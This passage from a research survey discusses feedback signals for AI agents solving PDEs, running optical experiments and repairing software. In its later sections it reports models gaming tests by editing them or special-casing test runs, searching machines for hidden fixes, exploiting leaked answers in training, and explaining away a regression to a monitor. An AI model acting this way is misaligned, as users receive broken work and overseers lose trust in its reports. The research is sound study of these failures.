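*RSI-PDEbench* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the program has to identify the equation as well as solve it, whereas so far the user has known the equation. The 1,001 cases come from 42 templates, each of which fixes a type of equation and a way of generating its data. In each case the program receives the source terms, the initial and boundary conditions, a library of possible equations, and 256 sampled values of the solution, but not the equation or its coefficients. For nearly all templates, it passes if its error relative to a reference solution is at most 0.002, both over the whole run and at the final time, and it meets the initial and boundary conditions.

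Lu and colleagues also built RSI-PDE, a harness (the software that runs the model, its tools and its tests) that uses residuals and errors at different stages. First, the agent obtains an approximate solution, either by smoothing the samples or from its current solver. It puts this function into each candidate equation, fits the coefficients and computes

‖sum of the terms‖ / (sum of the sizes of the terms + ε)

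The ratio is near 0 if the terms cancel and near 1 if they do not cancel at all. The division prevents an equation from scoring well only because its terms are small. The agent keeps at most five equations.

It then writes or revises solvers for those equations and measures their errors on public cases with reference solutions. These errors guide how it chooses the equation and coefficients and repairs the solver. Under the main acceptance rule, a revision must lower the average validation error by more than 0.5% without raising the error on any case by more than 25%, among other conditions. On the hidden test cases, the finished program can use only the public inputs, residuals and fit to the samples.

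Lu and colleagues use a toy Burgers problem with a true viscosity of 0.01 to illustrate what residual minimisation and error feedback each contribute. Minimising the residual on a smoothed solution gives an estimate of 0.0171, and error feedback then brings it to 0.0101. The first estimate is probably too high because smoothing widens steep fronts, as a higher viscosity would.

The baselines for RSI-PDE were ordinary coding agents with the same resource limits: Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The Full setting has no noise. Noisy adds random errors half as large as the signal, and Hard-OOD uses templates or coefficients outside those used during development. The table gives the number of test cases passed.

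| Model | Full (210): agent | Full: RSI-PDE | Noisy (160): agent | Noisy: RSI-PDE | Hard-OOD (278): agent | Hard-OOD: RSI-PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 193 | 196 | 76 | 120 | 245 | 254 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 104 | 83 | 93 | 81 | 102 |
| GPT-6.1 | 189 | 193 | 90 | 97 | 261 | 261 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 187 | 92 | 98 | 224 | 238 |

In the Full setting, the average pass rate was 28.7% for programs written once without repair, 78.6% for the ordinary agents and 81.0% for RSI-PDE. Most of the gain therefore came from running and repairing programs, which both kinds of agent did.

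Most of the differences between the two are small, and nearly all the agent results come from single runs. Lu and colleagues ran only one combination three times, Opus 5.5 with Claude Code in the Full setting, and the count ranged from 187 to 198. RSI-PDE's lead of three cases there could easily be chance. Its lead of 44 cases with Opus 5.5 in the Noisy setting is less likely to be chance, but RSI-PDE also made more calls to the model in that setting (278 against 187).

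Even that result does not show that the residuals helped, because RSI-PDE also differs from the ordinary agents in its memory, instructions and rules for accepting changes, and the ordinary agents had error feedback too. Lu and colleagues ran no ablation that removes the residual shortlist and did not measure how often the true equation survived it. They acknowledge that attributing the gain to the shortlist would require such a test.

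A wave sin(kx) that fades at the rate νk² satisfies both the heat equation with diffusion ν and an equation for plain exponential decay, so samples of this wave can't be used to distinguish them. The check can also be circular when the approximate solution comes from the agent's current solver. If that solver solves the wrong equation, its output will have a small residual in that same equation.

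After testing, Lu and colleagues computed the residual of each final solution in the true equation and compared it with the error. In the Hard-OOD setting, the two had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 for GPT-5.5, whose programs failed most of the cases, and 0.38 to 0.66 for the other models, whose programs passed most of them. Residuals seem to separate bad solutions from good ones better than they rank the good ones.

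Residual and error can even rank two solvers in opposite orders. In the Noisy setting with GPT-6.1, RSI-PDE had a lower median error than Codex (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ versus 5.7 × 10⁻⁷) but a higher median residual (0.0021 versus 0.00028). The evaluator estimates derivatives from the returned grid values, and Lu and colleagues point out that this creates a floor on the residual that depends on the grid's resolution. A very accurate solution on a coarse grid can therefore have a larger residual than a less accurate one on a fine grid.

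### Which checks close which gaps

In an appendix, Fazliani and Udell list extra feedback that GPT-4o suggested for each of their five equations. Several of the suggestions address the gaps above. Fazliani and Udell offer them as examples and leave building an agent that chooses such checks to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how a loop would respond to the checks.

| Gap | Suggested check | What it measures |
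|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting profile or boundary values | Initial and boundary mismatch | Difference between the output and the given values |
| Damping that the solver's own formula hides | Amplitude damping | Change in the height of each wave |
| Shocks that move at the wrong speed | Conservation drift | Change in totals such as mass, momentum and energy |
| Unphysical weak solutions | Entropy | Increases in the total of u²/2 |
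| Kinks between grid cells in Darcy flow | Residual-jump estimator | Residual inside cells and jumps in flow between them |

The zero function fails the initial-condition check. The amplitude check detects the 3% loss in the upwind example but misses a wave that keeps its height but moves too slowly, so GPT-4o suggested a separate phase check. For advection, a solution with the correct height and phase for every wave is exact, so the two checks together are as strong as comparison with a reference solution. GPT-4o's list also describes the advection residual as "discretized consistently with the scheme", a choice that hides the damping.

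Conservation drift detects a jump that moves at the wrong speed, because the total of u changes even though the equation still holds on both sides of the jump. For advection, GPT-4o's formula divides the change in the total by the initial total, which is zero for a plain sum of sine waves like most of PDEBench's profiles, so an evaluator would have to use the absolute change instead. A solver can also conserve the total and still be inaccurate, as the upwind scheme does when it flattens the wave while conserving the total exactly.

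The suggested entropy check would miss the rigid block. It adds up the energy over the whole domain and penalises any increase, but the block loses energy at its front edge as fast as it creates energy at its rear edge, so the total stays constant. The block also passes GPT-4o's other two Burgers-specific checks, on the average of u and on its total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls). Applying the entropy inequality separately to each grid cell would reject the block. However, GPT-4o wrote these checks for PDEBench's viscous equation, whose solutions are smooth, so an accurately computed residual is much more informative there.

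One suggested check for gas flow has the same weakness as the upwind residual. It is meant to test the balance of mass, momentum and energy at shocks, but its formula is the update rule of a finite-volume scheme. If the evaluator takes the flows between cells from the solver, any finite-volume solver gets a residual of zero.

Darcy flow needs a check on what happens between cells. The equation is −∇·(a∇u) = f, where u is the pressure, a the permeability of the material and f the source. In one dimension, with a = 1, no source and u = 0 at both ends, the only solution is u = 0. A tent-shaped function with slope 1 on the left half and −1 on the right also satisfies the equation inside each half and at both ends. Its fault is the jump of 2 in the slope at the peak. The residual-jump estimator combines the two kinds of error:

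η² = Σ over cells (h² ‖residual in the cell‖² + Σ over edges h ‖jump in flow‖²)

where h is the diameter of the cell or the length of the edge. For a finite-element solution that satisfies its own grid equations, η bounds the error up to a constant. Programs written by a language model may not satisfy any such equations, and then η can be far too small. With a = 1 and f = 1 on a unit square of 128 × 128 cells, the output u = 0 gets η = 0.011, although its error, measured by the size of the gradient, is 0.19. A cell-by-cell mass balance, also on GPT-4o's list, would show that the whole source is unaccounted for.

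None of these checks removes the factor ‖A⁻¹‖. The matrix example has no boundary conditions or energy to check, so they cannot catch the wrong guess (1, 0). Measuring an error directly requires a problem with a known answer. The standard way to make one is to choose a function, put it into the equation and add whatever remains as a source term. The chosen function is then the exact solution of the new problem, so the solver's error on it is easy to compute. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used such manufactured solutions to verify the solvers from which their model first learned.

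For the reinforcement learning that followed, they multiplied a reward for a small error by a reward for a suitable residual. With ρ for the size of the solver's residual and ρ* for that of the reference solution, the second reward falls as

|ρ − ρ*| / (ρ* + ε)

increases. The zero function gains nothing from its perfect residual here, but a solver that satisfies the equation better than the reference does also loses reward. Compared with rewarding only programs that ran and returned valid output, the full reward raised the models' results by 8 to 13 percentage points and cut the nRMSE by 38%. That comparison adds the error and the residual at the same time, so it does not isolate the residual's contribution.

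In *Agentic Symbolic Search*, Yu, Zhai and Yang (2026) had coding agents search for formulas that approximately solve an equation. The agents could change how they fitted a formula, but a fixed evaluator scored the residual. They compared the results with independent numerical solutions only after the search. On a model of a flow that becomes infinite in finite time, the best search reduced the mean squared residual from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.7 × 10⁻²⁰. The final formula had a relative error of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the square root of the final mean squared residual, so the residual was a good guide to the error in this case.

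The agents also changed the form of the solution by deriving a missing term from the equation. This term governs how the solution fades at large distances, and adjusting the coefficients of the starting formula could not supply it. Three agents that each worked in a single session, without the repeated search, also found the term, but their median error was about 20 times that of the full searches.

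## Score-only feedback against physical checks in optical experiments

In a laboratory, as in equation solving, a score can improve while the result doesn't. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when language models run optical experiments. In one condition the models saw only a score, and in the other they also saw residuals that described the physical state of the experiment. At each step, the model picked an executable procedure, such as projecting a particular pattern or reconstructing a surface from recorded images. It could also combine procedures or write a new one.

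The model has three tasks. In beam shaping, it adjusts a mask that turns a laser beam into a target pattern of light. In interferometry, it works out the phase of a light wave from the fringes that appear when two beams overlap. In structured-light reconstruction, the easiest task to follow in detail, it measures the shape of a surface.

### How structured light measures a surface

A projector casts striped patterns onto an object, and a camera photographs the object from another angle. If a program can identify which projector column lit a camera pixel, it can compute the depth there. The light from one column forms a flat sheet, the pixel receives light along a straight line, and the surface point lies where the line meets the sheet.

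To label the columns, the projector shows a series of black-and-white patterns that give each column its own sequence of black and white. *3D Reconstruction using Structured Light from off-the-shelf components* (2022) calculates that eleven patterns are enough for a projector with 1,920 columns, because eleven black-or-white choices give 2,048 sequences. The usual numbering is Gray code, in which neighbouring columns differ in only one pattern, so a pixel on the border between two columns gets one of their two labels. In ordinary binary numbering, columns 1023 and 1024 differ in all eleven patterns, so a pixel on the border between them could get almost any label.

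Gray code doesn't help with every error. According to *GUSLO* (2025), decoding fails most easily at the edges of stripes, and poor exposure makes this problem worse by reducing the contrast between black and white. If the camera misreads the coarsest pattern, which splits the code into two halves, at a pixel lit by column 300, the program labels the pixel as column 1747. It still computes a depth, but a badly wrong one.

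Shadows cause similar trouble because the camera can see places that the projector's light does not reach, and a program may decode the noise there as a pattern. *3DUNDERWORLD-SLS* (2014), an open-source scanner, photographs the object once under each of the two plain colours and discards pixels whose brightness hardly changes.

If the score is coverage, the share of pixels with a depth value, a wrong depth counts as much as a right one. A loop that selects for coverage will therefore favour a program that decodes shadowed pixels over one that discards them.

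### Residuals, score and true performance

Xu and colleagues keep three quantities apart:

| Quantity | What it measures | Shown to the model |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, the residual vector | Departures from several physical conditions, each reported separately; in structured light, unusable depth values and gaps in coverage | Only in the residual condition |
| L₂, the visible score | Overall progress, as one number | Always |
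| L₃, the true performance | Agreement with a withheld reference, such as the real heights of the surface | Never |

The evaluator computes L₁ and L₂ from what the instruments record during the experiment, so neither needs the reference. L₂ is the proxy, written S(p) earlier. L₃ is a held-out check that comes close to V(p), the intended value. Xu and colleagues could measure L₃ because they ran the comparison in digital twins, simulations of the instruments in which the true surface is known.

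They counted a decision as a score increase without physical improvement when

ΔL₂ > τ₂ and ΔL₃ ≤ τ₃

where Δ is the change after the decision and each τ is a tolerance. The tolerance for the score comes from how much repeated measurements vary. With both tolerances at 0.02, for example, a procedure that raises the score from 0.60 to 0.70 and the true performance from 0.50 to 0.51 would count.

### How often the score misled the models

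Xu and colleagues tested each kind of feedback with each of two instructions. The neutral instruction was to give the next valid procedure within the remaining budget, and the score-priority instruction was to put an immediate increase in the score first. Problems, available procedures and budgets were the same in all four combinations. The comparison covered 90 problems and 7,486 valid decisions. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek v4 pro and Qwen 3.7 Max were tested on the full design, while Claude Opus 4.7 was tested on a separate subset of 60 problems, with 411 valid decisions.

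The table gives the share of decisions that raised the score without physical improvement.

| Instruction | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Score priority | 39.0% | 1.9% |

Telling the models to prioritize the score added 15.4 percentage points when they saw only the score and 1.0 point when they also saw residuals. Prompting a model to pursue a higher score appears to be much riskier when the score is its only feedback.

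The gap between the two kinds of feedback held for all 25 combinations of tolerances that Xu and colleagues tried. It also held for GPT-5.1 with its reasoning mode on, although the main experiments had reasoning switched off.

The score was a better proxy in some of the three tasks than in others. In beam shaping, it could rise while light spilled outside the intended region, because it did not fully account for stray light. In structured light, apparent coverage could grow without adding valid depth values. Interferometry had fewer such cases, and residuals had less to correct there, because a better fit to the recorded fringes usually meant a better phase measurement.

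### Reaching the target and staying there

A low rate of misleading decisions does not show that the experiments went well, because a model that never raised the score would have a rate of zero. Xu and colleagues therefore used 270 separate test problems to measure how often L₃ reached a target and stayed above it until the end.

With residuals, the models succeeded in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for the four reference strategies. Those strategies were a fixed sequence written by experts, random choice, selection by the score alone, and a placebo, which gave the model numbers that looked like residuals but were unrelated to the experiment.

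The models with residuals also used less of the budget, averaging 61.7% compared with 70.8% to 86.0% for the others. Xu and colleagues counted every failure as using the full budget, so this figure partly reflects the success rate. Successful runs with residuals used about half the budget on average.

Some runs reached the target but later fell below it. In interferometry under shifted conditions, which differed in a planned way from the familiar ones, this happened in 12 of the 40 runs with residuals that reached the target and in 9 of the 11 with the fixed sequence.

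The models with residuals had only a small advantage over stronger methods. Under shifted conditions, they used 2.6 percentage points less of the budget than constrained Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search that uses earlier results to choose the next trial within set limits, and 4.6 points less than methods built for each task. Under familiar conditions, they had no advantage over the search, and the task-specific methods used 2.7 points less of the budget. The models' final results were also slightly worse, by 1.2% to 2.0% of the full scale. Someone with a well-understood instrument and a good conventional method would gain little by switching.

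### Which part of the feedback helped

The placebo rules out one simple explanation, that models do better whenever they get more numbers to look at. Its channels matched the real residuals in number, timing and range of values, yet the models that saw the real residuals reached and held the target more often and used less of the budget. (A similar placebo appears later in experiments on test writing.)

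Xu and colleagues also tested whether the score was merely incomplete, so that one better number would be enough. They added up all the violations with equal weights and reported only the total. The rate of score increases without physical improvement was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% with the total, and 2.3% with the full list of residuals. The total therefore achieved about three quarters of the reduction seen with the full list, which makes it useful for a loop that can handle only one number.

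The rest of the benefit came from keeping the residuals separate. Suppose 30% of the depth values are unusable and 10% of the surface has no measurement. The total is 0.4, and it would be the same if the two figures were swapped. But the first case calls for more reliable decoding and the second for patterns that reach the missing areas, and the total doesn't show which is needed.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) calls this problem feedback aliasing and shows it in programs that models wrote for a simulated game. Ten players share an orchard where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and cleaning leaves the player who does it worse off. Too little and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward but need opposite corrections. One version of the loop reported only the reward, and the other added four measures, including how equally the players shared the reward and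 how late in the game apples were still available.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs reached an average efficiency of 1.79 with the reward alone and 2.75 with the extra measures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's reached 1.14 and 1.37. With the reward alone, the models' programs assigned fixed cleaning roles, whereas with the extra measures they sent out more cleaners as pollution rose. In a second game, where the reward already indicated the direction of improvement, the extra measures hardly changed efficiency. Gallego ran each configuration only three times and the ranges overlap, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the change in the code fits the explanation well.

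In the optical experiments, models also used less of their budget when the feedback was labelled. Xu and colleagues gave some models the correct residual values with the names removed and the order shuffled. Restoring the names, units, directions and limits cut budget use by 8.6 percentage points, and describing the physical condition behind each residual cut it by another 5.3 points.

However, more text in the feedback does not always help. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a loop in which a model improves the harness around another model. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the loop reported only scores, 57.0% when it also reported a full record of each example, and 34.9% when it reported scores with a written summary. The suggested reason for the low result is that the summary hid which step of the program had failed. The drop from 41.0% to 34.9% may be noise, but the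 summary was clearly less useful than the full record.

Xu and colleagues compared OPERA's language models with a fixed rule, a ranking written in advance for each task, that used the same residuals and procedures. Over all conditions, the models used only 0.9 percentage points less of the budget than the rule. They used 2.5 points less under shifted conditions and 0.8 points more under familiar ones. OPERA's success therefore comes mostly from the residuals, with the models adding some ability to adapt when conditions change.

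### Which procedure the models chose

Xu and colleagues also tested whether residuals changed the choice of procedure at a given moment, which the success rates don't show. They copied the simulator's state at recorded decisions, ran the chosen procedure and five alternatives from that state, and checked which of the six improved L₃ the most.

In structured light, models that saw only the score picked the best procedure 2% of the time, below the roughly 17% expected from random choice. With residuals, they picked it 34% of the time, about twice the chance rate.

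These percentages deserve some caution because the structured-light audit used only three blocks of problems. With so few, the exact test that Xu and colleagues chose for such audits cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.25, however large the difference is. The change went in the same direction in all three tasks, though.

### Simulation, expert knowledge and the catalogue

The models made all of these decisions in simulation. Xu and colleagues then froze some of the selected procedures and ran them on real instruments, without sending any new residuals back to the models. In the main structured-light setup, the selected procedure needed 60.0% of the projection budget on average to reach its target, while a fixed Gray-code sequence needed 95.8%. The selected procedure also did better in two other setups. These results are good evidence that the procedures work on real equipment, but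 they don't show the effect of the feedback there, because no procedure selected by the score alone was run.

Oguz, Christian and colleagues (*In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents*, 2026) connected language models to real optics in the feedback loop. Their device sorts handwritten digits by using two adjustable masks to steer light onto one of three detectors. Masks trained on an idealised model of the device correctly classified 98% of the test digits in simulation but only 35% on the device. A coding agent that could send its own test patterns and see the camera images raised the device's accuracy to 91.1%, or 96.8% with notes from an earlier session. Reinforcement learning from the score alone stopped at about 52%.

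That comparison changes the method as well as the feedback. When Oguz and colleagues varied only the feedback, the agent's accuracy improved with camera images and with test patterns that used little of the budget, but not with extra rules about how to decide or use the budget. They ran this test on a calibrated model of the device, so the direct evidence about feedback again comes from simulation. The images helped the agent find improvements, but there was less need for them to expose false ones because the score was accuracy on practice digits, which is close to what the user wants.

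A more basic limit of OPERA is that its residuals depend on expert knowledge. Xu and colleagues knew that stray light and unusable depth values could mislead the score, and they supplied residuals for those faults. The fall from 39.0% to 1.9% therefore shows what feedback can achieve when its designers already know what the score leaves out. A similar fall can't be assumed for a new instrument with unknown faults, and residuals can also miss faults, as the checks on equation solvers showed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that each new instrument needs its own validated checks. Camera images don't require a list of known faults, but the model then has to work out what is wrong by itself.

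OPERA is also better evidence about choosing procedures than about writing programs, because most choices came from a catalogue. In a separate study of 60 attempts to generate a procedure, 53 produced one that ran. Of those, 24 matched or beat an existing procedure under the same budget, 17 did worse, 11 failed validation and one passed conditionally. None was new; 52 belonged to known families of algorithms and one was a partial match.

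The agents in Oguz and colleagues' experiment had more freedom, and one of them used the camera images to design the masks differently. It found that changing the digit moved the spots of light more than it changed their brightness. It then divided one mask into 49 blocks, measured where each block sent its light, and calculated where each spot had to land. After about a seventh of the measurement budget, the first version of this design had already beaten the final accuracy of the score-only methods.

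## Test suites as feedback for software repair

Xu and colleagues had to write physical checks for each optical instrument, but software projects usually have checks already. Developers keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. They run the suite whenever someone changes the code, and a language model that repairs the code can use it as its feedback signal.

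SWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing real software, uses test suites to grade the final program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the method. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the change that the developers made. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Others, called regression tests, pass before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model receives the report or request and the old code but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if all of them pass.

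Outside the benchmark, a model can usually run tests while it works and revise the code until the suite passes or the budget runs out. In reinforcement learning, the same test result is used as the reward.

### Three ways to pass the same test

One SWE-bench problem concerns a function in the mathematics library SymPy that looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when both are divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The bug report gave the example n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17.

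A general fix adds 0 to the solutions whenever p divides a. A fix that handles only the tested inputs would return 0 in this example but leave the bug for every other p. A model can also copy the developers' fix, which it may find on the machine or remember from its training data.

If the example in the bug report were the only test, all three programs would get the same score. The program that fixes only that input would leave the user with a broken function. The copied fix would work, but the next bug may have no existing fix to copy. Copying therefore does little harm to a user who only wanted this bug fixed, but a lot of harm to anyone who uses the score to measure ability or as a reward.

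### Why more attempts don't make an accepted program safer

Suppose a model writes independent candidates for a task until one passes. A share p of the candidates are right. The tests pass every right program and a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Right and accepted | p |
| Wrong and accepted | (1 − p)f |
| Wrong and rejected | (1 − p)(1 − f) |

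After a rejection the loop is back where it started and draws again, with the same odds. The program that it finally accepts is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, the accepted program is correct with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or 72%. With p = 0.01 and the same f, the probability is 34%.

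Allowing more attempts makes the repair loop more likely to accept a program, but it doesn't make an accepted program more likely to be right. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p = 0.05, and a wrong program passes the tests with probability f = 0.02. With a limit of ten attempts, the loop returns a right program 37% of the time, a wrong one 14% of the time and nothing the other 49%. With a limit of a hundred, it nearly always returns a program, and 28% of those programs are wrong. If p were 0.01, the tests would have to be improved until f was about 0.0005 for 95% of accepted programs to be right.

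Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests to accept programs and much larger suites as a held-out check. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. The formula predicts this even if the tests catch the same share of every model's mistakes, because a weaker model has a lower p. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up by trying again.

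Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect of penalizing bugs. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect program that was accepted lost between 0 and 8 points, and an unsolved task scored 0. When there was a penalty for bugs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was assumed to be free.

A best number of attempts exists because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the accuracy for a single task doesn't change with the number of attempts. Suppose f is 0.02, half of the tasks are easy with p = 0.5, and the rest are hard with p = 0.01. After ten attempts, the loop has accepted a program for nearly every easy task, and 98% of those programs are right. It has accepted one for only 26% of the hard tasks. Almost every program it accepts after that is for a hard task, and only 34% of those are right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does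 good, it's better to stop after ten attempts.

When ordinary tests reject a correct program, they force another attempt and make the program that is eventually accepted less trustworthy. If the tests in the first example rejected half of the correct programs, the 72% would fall to 57%. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a false rejection only requires another attempt.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of repairs after a change in a library's interface, measured how far better inputs can lower f. In a fixed collection of candidate programs, typical inputs alone let through 33.7% of the wrong ones. Adding an author-supplied edge case cut this to 5.8%, while the share of right programs that failed stayed at 1.0%. For a task with p = 0.05, this would raise the share of accepted programs that are right from 13% to 47%. However, the candidates were not written by a model in a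 loop, and a model's own mistakes may get through at a different rate.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but in a repair loop the model sees its earlier failures. A failure message can raise p by pointing to the bug, but it can also raise f by revealing which output would satisfy the test.

### When the test contradicts the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models write programs to satisfy tests that are wrong. They took 349 repair problems from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench that engineers had reviewed, and 103 short exercises from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They had Claude Sonnet 4 damage the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version makes one expected output wrong; in one exercise, the correct count was 2 and the damaged test expected 3. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts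 an existing one.

A program that follows the specification fails both versions of the suite, so any pass shows that the model followed the tests over the specification. For the repair problems, Zhong and colleagues kept a damaged suite only if the developers' fix and the unchanged code both failed it. They could not check the suites for the short exercises this way because they had no standard solutions for those exercises.

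The models could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten submissions and saw which tests failed after each one. The main instructions were strict. The model was not to change the tests, and if it found a flawed one, it was to stop rather than write code just to pass it. GPT-5's results depended heavily on the setting.

| Problems | Damage to the tests | Instructions | GPT-5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
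| Short exercises | Contradictory tests | Loose | 92% |
| Short exercises | Contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |
| Short exercises | One wrong output | Strict | 2.9% |
| Repairs | One wrong output | Strict | 76% |
| Repairs | Contradictory tests | Loose | 66% |
| Repairs | Contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| Repairs | Contradictory tests | Strict, with a way to hand the task to a human | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the repairs with contradictory tests and strict instructions, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, compared with an average of 38% across all the models. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

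GPT-5 dropped from 92% to 1% when only the wording of the instructions changed, so it was clearly able to notice the conflict. The loosest prompt told the model to pass all the tests, so a pass was partly a result of following instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 both stayed above 85% when the prompt asked them only to write a program that followed the specification and to leave the tests unmodified.

Strict wording reduced passes on impossible tasks much less for the repairs than for the exercises. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because the models had a full set of tools for the repairs and only a plain submission loop for the exercises. Zhong and colleagues found that more elaborate set-ups mostly led to more such passes. Giving GPT-5 and o3 the option to flag the task for human attention and end the run lowered their rates to 9% and 12%. The same option lowered the rate much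 less for Claude Opus 4.1.

A model that follows a test instead of the bug report may have guessed the developers' intent correctly, because in a real project a test is often a better record of what they want than a hastily written report. This could explain some of the passes with one wrong output, but not the passes with contradictory tests, which no consistent program can satisfy.

To pass the tests for impossible tasks, some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with the models that mostly edited them, and it maintained the pass rate on the original problems. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero but also lowered performance on the original problems.

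When models could make several submissions instead of one, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on the original repair problems and from 33% to 38% on the impossible ones with contradictory tests. Feedback helped the models find more real fixes, but also more fixes that only satisfied the tests.

Reading the program afterwards is an unreliable safeguard. Zhong and colleagues gave records of the runs to two Claude models, which detected 86% to 89% of the bad passes on the short exercises but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated behaviour that the task was meant to remove and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation.

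### Looking for an answer that already exists

When a bug is very hard, a model may not know how to write any code that passes the tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models then search for the developers' fix. Earlier reports of this behaviour came from public benchmarks, so Gui used unseen problems. Gui also hardened the environment against leaks of the answer, so no search could succeed.

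Nearly every model Gui tested tried anyway. Some searched the project's history and then the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Most attempts were on the hardest problems. Models differed in whether, how often and how widely they searched. Gui has released records of the runs.

These are attempts, not successes, and a search is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Programmers regularly read a project's history because an old change often explains why the code is the way it is. Searching a whole machine for a newer version of the source is harder to explain as debugging.

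Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The experiment observed finished models, so it can't establish where the habit came from. But *Maco-RL* (2026), a report from the same month on a system for training agents on several kinds of tasks, shows that training can give models the opportunity to learn it. In early experiments, its models earned rewards by using reference code they could still access, mostly by retrieving the fix from the project's history or taking the missing function from another copy of the code.

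Reinforcement learning would strengthen the search under those conditions, and better tests would not prevent it, because the copied code was correct. *Maco-RL* removed the leaks by deleting the revealing history and leftover copies, and it protected the test files from changes. Such leaks are common enough to need routine checks. Audits for *Avalon-M1* (2026), another training project, led to fixes in 60 environments that had exposed reference answers, grading criteria or the names of hidden tests.

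### Correct fixes that fail

Test suites also reject some correct fixes. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
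|---|---|
| Tests that require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests of features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, where one would expect broken tests, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

The SymPy problem is one of them. The developers fixed three separate bugs in a single change, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only the missing zero. A model that adds the zero correctly can still fail because of the other two bugs. In another problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A working fix that gives its helper a different name fails before the tests compare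 any results.

A model that has memorized the developers' change does not have this difficulty, because it can supply the name. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. One problem from Django, a web framework, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

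To find out how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a version of GPT-5.2 about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix with the correct line numbers.

A narrow test that accepts only fixes using a particular name can strongly favour recall. Suppose a model derives a working fix in 60% of its attempts and guesses the required name in one in twenty of those. In another 10% of attempts it remembers the original fix, and the rest fail. Then 3% of all attempts pass by derivation and 10% by recall, so recall accounts for about 77% of the passes, although derivation produced six times as many working fixes.

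When a model passes the tests because it remembered the name, its benchmark score overstates how well it would repair a new project. Using the test result as a reward also reinforces the wrong behavior. Under the GRPO formula, a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on the weights, since every reward equals the mean. If one attempt passes because the model remembered the name, training reinforces that attempt and pushes the model away from the working fixes in the same group.

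OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. A few months later it audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the flaws were again strict tests or missing requirements. But the engineers who reviewed the tasks also marked 9.4% of the benchmark as having mainly the opposite problem, tests that cover so little that an incomplete fix can pass. (An automated review with human supervision put that share at 4.1%.)

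Both kinds of error probably have the same cause. As OpenAI explains, developers write tests to validate one specific change, often after discussing it at length with colleagues who already know what it should do. They have no reason to make the tests fair to a stranger who has read only a summary. The tests fit the developers' solution for much the same reason that PDEBench's stored data favoured solvers like the one that generated it.

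### What a model keeps after training on flawed tasks

A bad habit that a model learns in training can persist afterwards and carry over to other tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic by deliberately reproducing a mistake that a careless developer might make. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be exploitable.

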